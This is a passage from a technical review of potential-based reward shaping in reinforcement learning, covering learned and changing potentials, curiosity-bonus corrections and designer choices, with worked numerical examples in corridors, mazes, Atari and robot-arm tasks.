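| Adapting the whole network | Median return reached 200 after 4 update steps | MAML, from the same starting weights, took 8 steps |
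| New DQN learner, two discrete actions | Reached 200 | Had not reached 200 without shaping |
| New DDPG learner, continuous force | Learned much faster | Return first fell below 25 without shaping |

MAML learns starting weights that can be adapted to solve a new task in a few gradient steps. The comparison with MAML may overstate the adaptive method's advantage. In the maze plots, each step of the adaptive method consists of two gradient updates, one for A and one for V. If the cartpole plot counts steps the same way, the adaptive method's 4 steps involve as many updates as MAML's 8.

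The DDPG result is more distinctive because the prior came from tasks with two possible pushes, yet it helped DDPG choose forces on a continuous scale. MAML's starting weights could not transfer this way because the network has an output for each discrete action.

The mazes gave a reward of 1 only at the goal and had a limit of 50 steps. Zou and colleagues trained one prior on 800 open maps of 10 × 10 squares and another on 4,000 maps of 8 × 8 squares with random obstacles. On new maps, agents learned faster and more steadily both with the fixed potential and with adaptation. The learned potential generally rose towards the goal, though not exactly symmetrically around it. A later version, *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (2021), also reports better results than hand-designed shaping on grids, learned intrinsic rewards, and the strong DQN variant Rainbow on CoinRun,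 a video game played from pixels.

These comparisons measure learning only on the new task and exclude meta-training, which for cartpole involved 5,000 sampled tasks. The method therefore reduces total training only if many similar tasks follow.

### Environments with different state spaces

All of Zou and colleagues' tests kept the state space the same. *HMRL* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this restriction by translating the states of each environment into a common "meta-state". The potential is then φ(h(s; z)), where h is the translation and z describes the environment, for example by its size. This is still a function of the state, so the 1999 theorem applies once the potential is no longer being trained.

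Ideally, φ would be the average optimal value of the original states that share a meta-state. Hua and colleagues instead use the returns that agents obtained, and train h and φ alongside a shared policy.

The experiments with HMRL used simulated 3D hallways and mazes in which the agent had to reach a red box. One environment showed the scene from the agent's own viewpoint and another from outside. HMRL learned faster than MAML and two meta-learning methods for sparse rewards, and faster than a version of HMRL without meta-states. The learning curves suggest that experience from the easier outside view helped the agent with the first-person view.

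However, the designers supplied much of the translation. In the hallway, the meta-state was a list of coordinates for the agent and the box, and h involved no learning. In the maze, h was a linear function that used the environment's size to produce a common miniature map. The method can therefore combine different environments when somebody already knows what they have in common.

A test in a new hallway shows how an imperfect potential can mislead an agent. Before Hua and colleagues adapted the potential to the hallway, it peaked away from the box. In the first-person version, agents trained with it tended to walk towards that side. After the adaptation, the false peak disappeared and the paths became more direct. The false peak had not changed the optimal policy, but the agents had not yet reached that policy.

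### Simplified states and reward predictors

An agent can also learn a potential from its current task, if a simpler version of that task is quicker to learn. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, learn a value function over abstract states, each standing for many real ones, and use it as the potential while the main learner trains. One version divides the state space into coarse cells. The other builds a model of the environment under the "free space" assumption, which treats unexplored places as passable, and computes values from it.

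In a corridor of 50 states, for example, a coarse learner might use ten blocks of five. Value from the goal then has to pass through only ten entries to reach the start. But Φ is flat within each block, so the shaping reward guides the agent only on steps that cross a block boundary. In the middle of a block, the agent gets the same shaping reward for stepping left as for stepping right.

Burden and Kudenko (*Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) found that an earlier method of this kind, MultiGrid Reinforcement Learning, did not extend well to deep learning. They adapted it for DQN and reported significantly better performance. *APF+* (2025) also learns a potential from information the agent collects during training, and is aimed at games with high-dimensional inputs.

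Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, build the potential from a reward predictor. They let an agent act at random for 10,000 steps in a grid of two rooms and labelled each state with the reward that followed it. One predictor learned only the immediate reward. The other learned γᵐr, where r is the reward at the end of the episode and m is the number of steps until then, for up to 64 steps. The potential is the prediction multiplied by a weight that falls to zero as training proceeds, which limits the damage from prediction errors. In these experiments the predictor was fixed before policy training began, although they say it could keep learning.

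The benefit of shaping depended on the environment. In the two-room grid, shaping with the immediate-reward predictor slowed ACKTR, one of the two learners. Shaping also made ACKTR worse in a small room with a gap in a column of lava, where there were few states to explore. In a larger grid of four rooms, with random start and goal positions, ACKTR did best with the immediate-reward predictor. The other predictor gave high values to some corners far from the goal, and Hlynsson and Wiskott suspect that this distracted the agent.

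### The agent's current estimate as the potential

A Q-learner already has an estimate of V*, namely the highest Q-value in each state. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use this estimate as the potential, multiplied by a constant η:

Φ(s) = η · max_a Q(s, a)

The BSRS method needs no second network or extra experience, and adding it to an existing value-based learner takes one line of code. But its only source of information is the learner itself, so if every Q-value is zero because the agent has never found a reward, the potential is zero everywhere.

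Using an agent's estimates in its own reward creates a feedback loop. Write V(s) for max_a Q(s, a). After each step, the Q-learner moves its estimate towards

R − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′)

If V is too high by 1 in some state, the target for that state falls by η, and the target for a state leading to it rises by γ(1 + η), compared with γ in ordinary Q-learning. At γ = 0.99 and η = 2, the targets change by −2 and +2.97. The decrease corrects the overestimate but may push it too far down, and the increase gives the preceding state a larger error than the original.

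Adamczyk and colleagues add the two effects to bound how much an error can grow when the learner replaces all its estimates at once. For positive η, the errors are certain to shrink if

η + γ(1 + η) < 1, which means η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

Values of η between −1 and 0 are also safe. The upper limit is 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Within this range, V converges to V*/(1 + η) and the potential converges to ηV*/(1 + η). (The printed theorem omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.) At γ = 0.99 the potential is therefore at most 0.5% of V*, so the guarantee covers only very weak shaping.

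HMRL has a similar loop because its published formula fits the potential φ to returns that include the shaping reward. If φ is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards from any state onwards add up to minus the φ of that state. The formula therefore fits φ to the task return minus φ, and φ settles at half the task return.

Keeping η within its proven limit guarantees convergence but may not be necessary. In a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, BSRS kept improving until η was about three times that limit, and at its best it needed roughly 20% fewer rounds of updates than ordinary learning.

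The corridor suggests one reason still larger values of η can work. If an agent in state 3 always steps right and η = 2, the target is 1 − 2V(3). If the learner replaces its estimate with the target each time, the estimate goes from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and −5, and diverges. If the learner moves the estimate only a tenth of the way towards the target each time, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219, and settles at 1/3, which is V*/(1 + η). Deep learners also update their estimates in small steps.

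Adamczyk and colleagues tested BSRS with DQN on 40 Atari games, using γ = 0.99, 10 million steps and five seeds per setting. They tried six positive values of η from 0.5 to 10. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level, and η ≈ 2, about 400 times the proven limit, worked best overall. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and by more than 100% in five, and fell in six.

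The counts for individual games are probably too favourable, because picking the best of six noisy averages raises the result even when η has no effect. Some of the gain may also simply come from a larger effective step size. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a basic learner of state values, BSRS gives the same updates as unshaped learning with rewards divided by 1 + η and a step size 1 + η times as large, so η = 2 triples the step size. The equivalence is not exact for DQN, but the Atari runs used the same learning rate for every η, so they do not show how much a higher learning rate alone would have helped.

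### Potentials from a vision-language model

Knowledge from outside the task can supply what the agent's own estimates lack at the start. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, obtain it from a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that answers questions about images in text. Their method, VLM-PBRS, begins with 10,000 steps of exploration. It then repeats the following steps every 4,000 steps:

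1. Draw 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience.
2. Ask the VLM which image in each pair is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer", with "no difference" as a possible answer.
3. Train a network r_ψ to give the preferred image a higher score, using the same kind of loss as SORS.
4. Recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience with the new potential, and continue training the policy.

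The potential is 0 in terminal states and 0.9 times a sigmoid of the score in all others, so it lies between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the shaped reward for that step is at least 0.1.

The experiments used seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four from MetaWorld and three from Franka Kitchen, a more cluttered environment. The VLMs were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Müller and Kudenko measured the VLMs' accuracy by having them compare 100 images per task in every combination. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%.

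| Task | Correct labels | Learning, compared with the sparse reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a hand-designed dense reward |
| Window open | 54.7% | Faster |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better, but slower and less reliable than in MetaWorld |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Better, but slower and less reliable than in MetaWorld |
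| Light switch | 60.4% | Better, but slower and less reliable than in MetaWorld |

The most relevant baseline was RL-VLM-F, which adds the learned score directly to the sparse reward instead of using it as a potential. It did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. This supports learning Φ instead of F when the labels are unreliable.

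The table alone shows little about how much accuracy matters, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Müller and Kudenko therefore replaced the VLM in the door task with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and the benefit was clear at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, agents at first did worse than with the sparse reward alone. But they still learned the task when every label was wrong, and eventually overtook the unshaped agents.

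Müller and Kudenko suggest that a potential pointing away from the goal helped by making exploration more efficient, since even wrong guidance moves the agent around. The small gains on the drawer and door tasks, where the VLM did no better than chance, may have the same cause. Müller and Kudenko also warn that the frequent changes to the potential may slow convergence.

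## Keeping the task's best policy while the shaping signal changes

The 1999 theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same only when Φ is fixed, but most learned potentials change as the agent trains. Müller and Kudenko, for example, retrain theirs every 4,000 steps. They argue that the best policy still doesn't change, because a 2012 result extends the theorem to changing potentials. Whether that result applies depends on which version of the potential is used in each of the shaping reward's two terms.

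### Pairing two versions of the potential

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, gave the potential a time index. If Φ_k is the potential at step k, the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The arrival term uses the version in force when the agent arrives in s′. The departure term uses the version that was in force when the agent arrived in s. Along a path, the discounted shaping rewards are

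[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + [γ²Φ₂(s₂) − γΦ₁(s₁)] + [γ³Φ₃(s₃) − γ²Φ₂(s₂)] + …

The shaping reward adds each state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts the same version of it when the agent leaves, so the middle terms cancel as before. After T steps, only γᵀΦ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀) remains.

A potential that fades out shows what goes wrong without this pairing. Suppose Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s′) = 3 and γ = 0.9, and a weight on the potential falls from 1 to 0.5 during the step from s to s′. There are two ways to compute the shaping reward:

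- Correct pairing: 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.65
- Scaling the old shaping term by the old weight: 1 × (0.9 × 3 − 2) = 0.7

When the agent leaves s′, the shaping term subtracts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is worth 1.35 after discounting. With correct pairing, the agent received exactly 1.35 on arrival, so the two cancel. With the scaled term it received 2.7, which leaves a net gain of 1.35 for having been in a state of high potential when the weight fell.

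This error is tiny when the weight fades slowly. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps, the excess for arriving in s′ is 0.000027. The pairing matters more when the potential changes abruptly, such as when a retrained network replaces the old one.

### A potential that never settles

Devlin and Kudenko found that Q-learners could learn the shortest route through a maze even while their potentials kept changing at random. Before 2012, some researchers had believed that an agent could not converge until its potential had. The shortest route took 41 steps. The agent received −1 for each step and 100 at the goal, and an episode ended after at most 1,000 steps. In one version, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was random between 0 and the distance to the goal, so it tended to draw the agent away from the goal.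 Q-learners with either potential took longer than an unshaped learner, but all of them learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes.

This shows that the potential does not have to settle, but random draws are a mild kind of change. The first version averages 25 in every state throughout training, and a learner with a small step size can average out the noise. The experiment did not test a potential that drifts, as one does while a network is still learning it.

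Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to any choice of initial Q-values, because those values are set before Φ changes. The correct shaped value of an action is its task value minus the current potential of the state, so when that potential changes, the values of all actions in the state should shift by the same amount. But the learner updates only the value of the action it takes.

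Suppose two actions in a state are worth 1 and 0.9, and the state's potential rises from 0 to 0.5. The correct shaped values fall to 0.5 and 0.4. If the learner takes the better action and corrects its value to 0.5, the worse action still has an estimate of 0.9 and looks better until the learner tries it too. Such errors are temporary if the learner stores its values in a table and explores enough. A neural network has to track the changing values in many states at once, and Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem does not cover how well it can do so.

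### What has to happen at the end of an episode

Two terms remain after the cancellation. Φ₀(s₀) is the same for every policy, but γᵀΦ_T(s_T) depends on where and when the agent stops. Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums an infinite series and does not state when this last term vanishes. Their maze was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it had one goal and the penalty for running out of time was far larger than any potential could offset.

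Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The agent starts in a state with potential 0 and chooses between them:

| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Shaped return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 109 |

The shaped agent chooses the worthless ending for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1). Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but the agent then keeps the potential of the state before the end. His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, so the agent gives back all the potential it has accumulated. He notes that this applies to changing potentials too.

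Without discounting, giving every end state the same potential preserves the best policy, whatever that potential is. With discounting, even a shared potential can change the best policy. Suppose one ending gives a reward of 1 on the first step and another gives 1.2 on the second. At γ = 0.9 their returns are 1 and 1.08, so the second is better. If both end states have a potential of 2, this adds 1.8 to the first return and 1.62 to the second. The totals are then 2.8 and 2.7, so the first becomes better.

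Grześ also treats time limits as endings. If an episode stops after 1,000 steps, the final state's potential must be 0 for that last step, although the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. This assumes the learner gives the final state a value of 0. If the learner instead estimates the return beyond the cut-off, it should keep the potential, because its estimate for that state already has the potential subtracted.

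A network that learns Φ will rarely output exactly 0 at these states, so the designer has to set Φ to 0 there. ROSA's shaping reward, b_t − b_{t−1}/γ, has the paired form, with b_t/γ as the potential of the next state, and needs a similar condition. If a stretch of shaping starts from b = 0, its discounted rewards add up to the discounted value of the last b. That value must therefore be 0, or at least not depend on what the Controller does.

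In a task that never ends, the last term vanishes if the potentials stay within fixed bounds. Without such bounds, it may not vanish. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the starting state's potential is 1 but grows by a factor of 1/0.9 on every step the agent waits there. Each step of waiting has a shaping reward of 0, while an agent that leaves for states with ordinary potentials gets a total shaping reward of −1. Waiting therefore has an unearned advantage of 1, as much as the goal in the corridor is worth. Potentials built from diverging value estimates, such as those BSRS can produce when η is too large, could exceed any fixed bounds.

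### Stored experience

The theorem also assumes that the system knows Φ_k when the agent leaves s and Φ_{k+1} when it arrives in s′. Many deep learners store transitions in a replay buffer and train on each of them several times, often long after the potential has changed. Suppose the potentials of s and s′ were 2 and 3 when the agent moved between them, and are now 4 and 6. With γ = 0.9, the stored shaping rewards depend on what the system recomputes:

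| Treatment of stored transitions | From s to s′ | From s′ to s |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded rewards | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Recompute only the arrival term | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Recompute both terms | 1.4 | −2.4 |

Recomputing only the arrival term makes the shaping reward positive in both directions. An agent that moved back and forth between the two states forever at these rates would collect about 20.7, so the bicycle problem occurs again. Bahrpeyma notes that no version of the theorem covers this case.

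Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives the static form of 1999. At that moment the shaped task has the same best policies as the original, but the learner faces a different shaped task after the potential next changes. The BSRS update described earlier does this, taking both values from the current estimate. Neither theorem establishes whether a learner keeps up with such a series of tasks.

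Keeping the recorded rewards preserves the pairing along the path the agent originally took, but the learner then mixes rewards from different versions of the potential. Suppose two equally good actions lead from s to s′, and the agent tried one only under the old potential and the other only under the new. Their recorded shaping rewards are 0.7 and 1.4, so the second looks better until the agent tries both under the same potential.

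Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer after every update. Bahrpeyma lists their guarantee as claimed but not verified, because their published description is unclear about whether they refresh one term or both. If they refresh both, the guarantee comes from the static theorem, not from the 2012 result they cite. Training would then have the correct objective at every stage, and the only doubt would be whether the learner can follow the changes.

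### Potentials that depend on the learner

A potential that follows a fixed schedule depends only on the state and the time, so adding a clock to the state turns the shaped task back into an ordinary MDP. If the potential is based on visit counts, adding the counts to the state does the same.

When Φ comes from the learner's own value estimates, the state would have to include every parameter of the network for the shaped reward to depend only on the state. Suppose the estimates give s and s′ potentials of 0.2 and 0.5 early in training and 0.8 and 0.9 later. At γ = 0.9, moving from s to s′ then gives a shaping reward of 0.25 at first and 0.01 later, although nothing in the environment has changed. The potentials still cancel along every path if the system uses the same version of a state's potential on entering the state and on leaving it. But the shaped reward is no longer a function of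 the environment's states alone, so the usual results about learning in a fixed MDP do not apply.

Bahrpeyma therefore warns against using a proof about the enlarged task to claim invariance for the original one. His review still lists BSRS and the online potential of Grześ and Kudenko among the methods that preserve the exact optimum. This classification means only that their shaping rewards have the right form, and it does not guarantee that a deep learner using them will preserve the optimum.

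### Turning any reward into a potential

Curiosity bonuses are not differences of potentials, so the results above do not directly guarantee that they preserve the task's best policy. An obvious remedy is to convert them into that form. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a general conversion for advice, meaning any extra reward that someone thinks might help. Their method learns the expected future advice for each action in each state and uses its negative as the potential, so that the differences in potential reproduce the advice.

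This potential can change which action looks best because it depends on the action. Shaping subtracts a state's potential equally from the values of all actions in that state, but it subtracts an action's potential only from that action's value. Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0.8, and the advice wrongly favours B, giving A a potential of 0 and B a potential of −0.5. The shaped values are 1 for A and 1.3 for B, so the agent chooses B. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action.

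According to Bahrpeyma, Behboudian and colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that the 2015 method can change the best policy, and that the correction removed much of its benefit. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice only when choosing actions. It gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero, so bad advice can delay the agent but not mislead it permanently.

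### Making the agent pay back its curiosity bonus

The first method of Forbes and colleagues (2024), potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its usual curiosity bonus on every step but subtracts the whole bonus return on the last one. During the episode, PBIM sets the potential Φ_t to −U_t, where U_t is the discounted bonus return from step t onwards. The difference γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t is then exactly the original bonus. After the last of N steps, the potential is −U₀/γᴺ, which produces the final subtraction.

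The starting potential, −U₀, depends on how much bonus the agent later collects, so the last term has to cancel it, which a terminal potential of 0 would not do.

Their second method, generalised reward matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. A matching function m gives the fraction of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The corrected reward is

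F′_t = F_t − Σ m(t, i) · F_i / γ^(t−i), summed over all steps i up to t

The division by a power of γ acts like interest, so that a later repayment has the same discounted value as the bonus. For example, with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bonus | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.932 |
| PBIM, repayment at the end | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.951 | 0 |
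| GRM, repayment one step later | 0.5 | −0.256 | −0.333 | 0 |

In the last row, the third bonus is deducted immediately because the episode is over. An agent that foresaw the deductions would ignore the bonuses. A learner's early estimates do not yet include the deductions, so the bonuses can still lead it to new places.

PBIM and GRM both apply to episodes that end, and both require that the bonus not depend on later actions. GRM must also subtract every bonus in full by the end of the episode, and no earlier than the agent receives it. For PBIM, Bahrpeyma adds that the total bonus return must not depend on the agent's actions. Curiosity bonuses have difficulty meeting this condition, since an agent usually has some control over how much novelty it encounters.

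Forbes and colleagues tested the methods in grid worlds with sparse rewards, where uncorrected bonuses led agents to settle on suboptimal policies, the problem the corrections are meant to prevent. These small environments do not show how the methods behave in long episodes, where cancelling the bonus at the end requires extreme penalties. At γ = 0.99, a bonus return of 1 requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode. Cancelling the bonus earlier avoids such large penalties but also removes the encouragement sooner.

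### Correcting the bonus with the agent's value estimates

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), also by Forbes and colleagues, drops the repayments. Its method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. From these it works out how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average on each count. The sum of the two numbers determines whether training makes the action more likely. ADOPS changes the bonus only when this sum would point the wrong way:

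- If the action is worse than average for the task, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the sum is at most −ε, where ε is a small positive number.
- Otherwise, ADOPS raises the bonus until the sum is at least 0.

Suppose an agent can watch a noisy television or head for the goal, and ε = 0.01:

| Action | Task | Bonus | Sum | Correction | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the television | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
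| Head for the goal | +0.1 | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

Without the correction, training would make the agent more likely to watch the television. Before the agent has found any task reward, all actions have the same task value, so accurate estimates never trigger a reduction and novelty can still guide the agent.

ADOPS allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions and does not need episodes that end. Its proof assumes that the training algorithm runs only stable policies once it has converged. In practice, ADOPS also depends on accurate task-value estimates. If the agent underestimates the value of an unfamiliar route, ADOPS may reduce the bonus that would have led the agent to explore it.

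The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, which has long episodes and distant rewards. Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while the earlier potential-based corrections failed to beat an agent with no bonus. This supports the change of approach, since a correction that preserves the best policy is of little use if it also cancels the exploration that the bonus encourages.

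### Potentials over what the agent knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) observe that exploration changes the agent's knowledge as well as its position. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state includes both. Its value combines the value of the information the agent can still acquire and the value of its physical situation given its current beliefs. A shaping reward helps if it encourages behaviour that increases either value.

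Since the history h_t of everything the agent has experienced determines its knowledge, they define a potential φ over histories:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

In the corridor, φ could be the fraction of the five states the agent has ever visited. With γ = 0.9, entering a fourth state for the first time gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12. A step that leaves the fraction at 0.6 gives −0.06. Once the agent has visited all five states, no action can raise φ.

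One proof covers meta-learning, where the aim is to find the learning algorithm that does best on average over a distribution of tasks. Shaping of this form always preserves the best algorithm, and no other form is guaranteed to. A second proof covers ordinary reinforcement learning. If φ is bounded and never falls during training, then for any tolerance there is a point in training after which the best policy for the shaped reward earns a task return within that tolerance of the best possible.

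Both requirements matter for the noisy television. If φ were the number n of different pictures the agent has seen, it could grow forever, and so could the reward for watching. With φ = n/(n + 1), the tenth picture raises φ by about 0.009 and the hundredth by about 0.0001, so the reward for each new picture shrinks. The second guarantee is weaker than policy invariance because it allows the bonus to mislead the agent for an unspecified time and afterwards ensures only a nearly optimal policy.

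### Methods that tune shaping by task return

Bahrpeyma's review sorts 21 additive methods by what drives their changes and by the strongest guarantee he accepts for each. Six preserve an exact optimum, and all six adapt to the agent's experience, such as its value estimates or the novelty of states. Another six tune the shaping reward based on measured performance: LIRPG, BiPaRS, behaviour alignment, ReLara, ROSA and a system that adjusts the weights of auxiliary rewards as a robot learns to drive. By his count, none of these is shown to preserve the exact optimum.

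ROSA's entry is debatable. Bahrpeyma credits it with a proof of convergence, but Mguni and colleagues also argue that its shaping leaves the Controller's best policy unchanged. If that argument holds, and the shaping rewards cancel at the end of each stretch, the count should be one instead of zero.

The review is also a preprint, and Bahrpeyma found its sources by following citations rather than searching systematically. He presents the gap as a property of the methods he reviewed, not as proof that the combination is impossible. He attributes the gap to the outer loop, which selects a reward for its effect on performance and so need not produce a difference of potentials unless the designer imposes that form.

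Requiring the shaping reward to come from a potential creates a difficulty for meta-gradients. As Gupta and colleagues pointed out, adding a potential does not change the expected policy-gradient update. An outer loop like LIRPG's, which computes how the shaping parameters affect that update, would therefore get an expected derivative of zero for every parameter of the potential. A potential does affect learners that build on their own value estimates, such as Q-learning, during training, so an outer loop could try several potentials with them and keep the one with which the agent learned fastest.

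## What each method fixes in advance, and what happens when it is wrong

Deriving the shaping reward from a potential limits the harm the reward can do, but someone still has to decide what the potential can depend on and how large it should be. Curiosity bonuses and learned rewards require similar decisions. Li and colleagues object on this basis that methods which learn shaping during training still depend on prior parametric knowledge and so can be misspecified. They state this objection in their introduction but do not test it. Their experiments compare their method with an unshaped learner and with simpler uses of the same data, but not with any of the six methods they criticize. The evidence therefore has to come from other sources, mostly the papers that introduced those methods.

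A designer's decisions fall into four groups:

- Features and form: the inputs to the shaping function, and the functions of those inputs that the method can represent.
- Scale: the size of the shaping reward compared with the task reward.
- Model of the learner: the outer loop's assumptions about how the policy responds to a change in shaping.
- Task distribution: the tasks on which the system trained before it met the present one.

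The table covers five of the six criticized methods and adds LIRPG, BiPaRS and SASR. "None" in the last column means the method learns on the task itself.

| Method | Features and form | Scale | Model of the learner | Task distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 288 features that help to guess the agent's action | η | None | None |
| RIDE | Similar features, plus visit counts within the episode | Weight of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the task | None | None |
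| AIRS | A pool of ready-made bonuses | Starting weight and its rate of decay | Later returns measure a bonus's worth | None |
| ExploRS | Groups of states for the visit bonus | λ and B_max | A table of preferences that looks one step ahead | None |
| Zou and colleagues | A network over a shared state space | Aims at V* itself | One Q-learning step | Pole lengths from 0.25 to 5, or maps of one size |
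| LIRPG | A reward network | λ, the best of six values on Atari | One policy-gradient step | None |
| BiPaRS | A learned weight times the designer's reward f | Size of f; weights start at 1 | One policy update (MGL version) | None |
| SASR | Distance between states, with a kernel width h | λ and the range of the success rate | None | None |

### A dead end that distance cannot describe

Suppose a designer decides that the potential should depend only on the distance to the goal:

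Φ(s) = −w · d(s)

Here d counts squares horizontally and vertically and ignores walls, so the only thing left to learn is w. The agent is in this maze, where # is a wall and the outer edge is closed:

```
.  .  .  .
.  #  #  .
.  #  #  .
A  B  #  G
```

Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Cell A is at distance 3 from the goal, but the route goes up the left side, across the top and down the right, which takes 9 steps. Cell B is at distance 2 but 10 steps away, because the only way out of B leads back through A. The two possible moves from A have these shaping rewards:

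| Move | With Φ = −w · d | With Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|
| Right, into B | 0.9 × (−2w) + 3w = 1.2w | 0.9 × 0.387 − 0.430 = −0.082 |
| Up, towards the way round | 0.9 × (−4w) + 3w = −0.6w | 0 |

To discourage the dead end, w would have to be negative. But on open ground, the shaping reward for a step towards the goal from distance d is (0.9 + 0.1d)w, so w has to be positive there. The outer loop therefore cannot find a single w that suits both places.

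Even without walls, this potential gives a step away from the goal a shaping reward of (0.1d − 0.9)w, which is positive at any distance above 9. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, by Müller and Kudenko, credits a 2009 paper by Grześ and Kudenko with the general result that every continuous potential gives the wrong sign to some small changes. Making the potential grow exponentially helps, because the sign then depends only on the size of the change, not on the agent's position.

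In the maze, the error only slows the agent down, because the shaping reward comes from a potential. An agent that starts in A and never reaches the goal collects a total shaping reward of 3w, however it moves. An agent that takes the long route to the goal collects the same 3w, plus a task return of 0.43.

The delay can be long, though. If a Q-learner starts with a table of zeros and moves back and forth between A and B, its estimate for this loop rises towards 3w, while its estimate for going up is still 0. Trying the move up doesn't make it look better, because the first three steps of the way round give rewards of −0.6w, −0.5w and −0.4w. If the agent moves in a random direction on 5% of its steps, it makes any particular exploratory move with probability 0.0125. Once it has learned to turn back in the cells along the left side, the probability of three such moves in a row is about 2 in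 a million. With enough exploration, the estimates for the way round also approach 3w, and the task reward can then determine which route has the higher estimate.

A bonus without the potential form can change the best policy. Suppose the designer pays w for every step that reduces the distance and nothing for other steps. Shuttling from A then earns w on every other step, which is worth

w / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26w

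The way round takes three steps without a bonus and then six with one, so it is worth 3.42w + 0.43. Above w ≈ 0.233, the best policy from A is to shuttle back and forth forever. In an empty room, the same bonus is harmless up to w ≈ 0.268. A designer who tested w = 0.25 there would see no problem, but the same value would make the agent abandon the goal in this maze.

### Inputs that leave something out

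Many published methods restrict the shaping function in a similar way, though few rely on a single distance. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), an expert designs rewards for an agent that must find its way through four rooms. The reward depends only on the agent's action and on which of nine 3 × 3 blocks it is in, or whether it is at the goal. With four actions, that leaves 40 numbers to choose. An action has the same reward in every square of a block, even if a wall or doorway makes it right in one square and wrong in the next. The grouping is meant to make the reward easy for people to interpret, and Devidze leaves discovering such structure automatically to future work.

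Newer multi-agent systems make similar choices. In *ARMS* (2026), all agents share the parameters of one shaping function, which in practice depends only on each agent's own observations and actions. If a teammate out of view is already doing a job, the function cannot use that fact to discourage an agent from doing it too, unless the agent's own observations reveal it.

In *MAESTRO* (2025), a language model revises the shaping reward during training, but it only sets parameters, such as the weights on delay and queue length, in templates that have already passed validation. The reward cannot include a quantity that is missing from every template. The weight of the whole shaping term varies with task difficulty, from 0.18 to 0.38.

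In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the inputs to the reward seem to have decided the result. ReLara, the sixth of the criticized methods, did better than their own method, SASR, on a robot task with a new random target in every episode. They attribute this to ReLara using the policy's actions to construct the reward, whereas SASR's success rates depend only on states.

### A constant that should not matter

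The most familiar question of scale is how heavily to weight a bonus. In the AIRS experiments, the best weight differed 20-fold between two small grid worlds. A less obvious question is what constant to add to the potential of every non-terminal state. The constant doesn't change the differences in potential between those states, and it doesn't change the best policy as long as the potential is 0 at the end of every episode. But Müller and Kudenko show that it can determine whether an agent learns the task within its step limit.

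The reason lies in the agent's initial estimates. If every estimate in a Q-learner's table starts at Q₀, the first update for an action moves its estimate towards r + F + γQ₀, where r is the task reward and F the shaping reward. The estimate therefore rises if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if r + F is smaller. Ideally, it should rise after a good step and fall after a bad one.

State 0 of the corridor shows what happens otherwise. With Φ = V* and γ = 0.9, stepping right has a shaped reward of 0, and stepping left into the wall has −0.073. The first updates then have these targets:

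| Initial estimate | Target, step right | Target, step left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.973 | Both estimates rise, so the agent repeats whichever step it tried first |
| 0 | 0 | −0.073 | Only the estimate for the wrong step falls |
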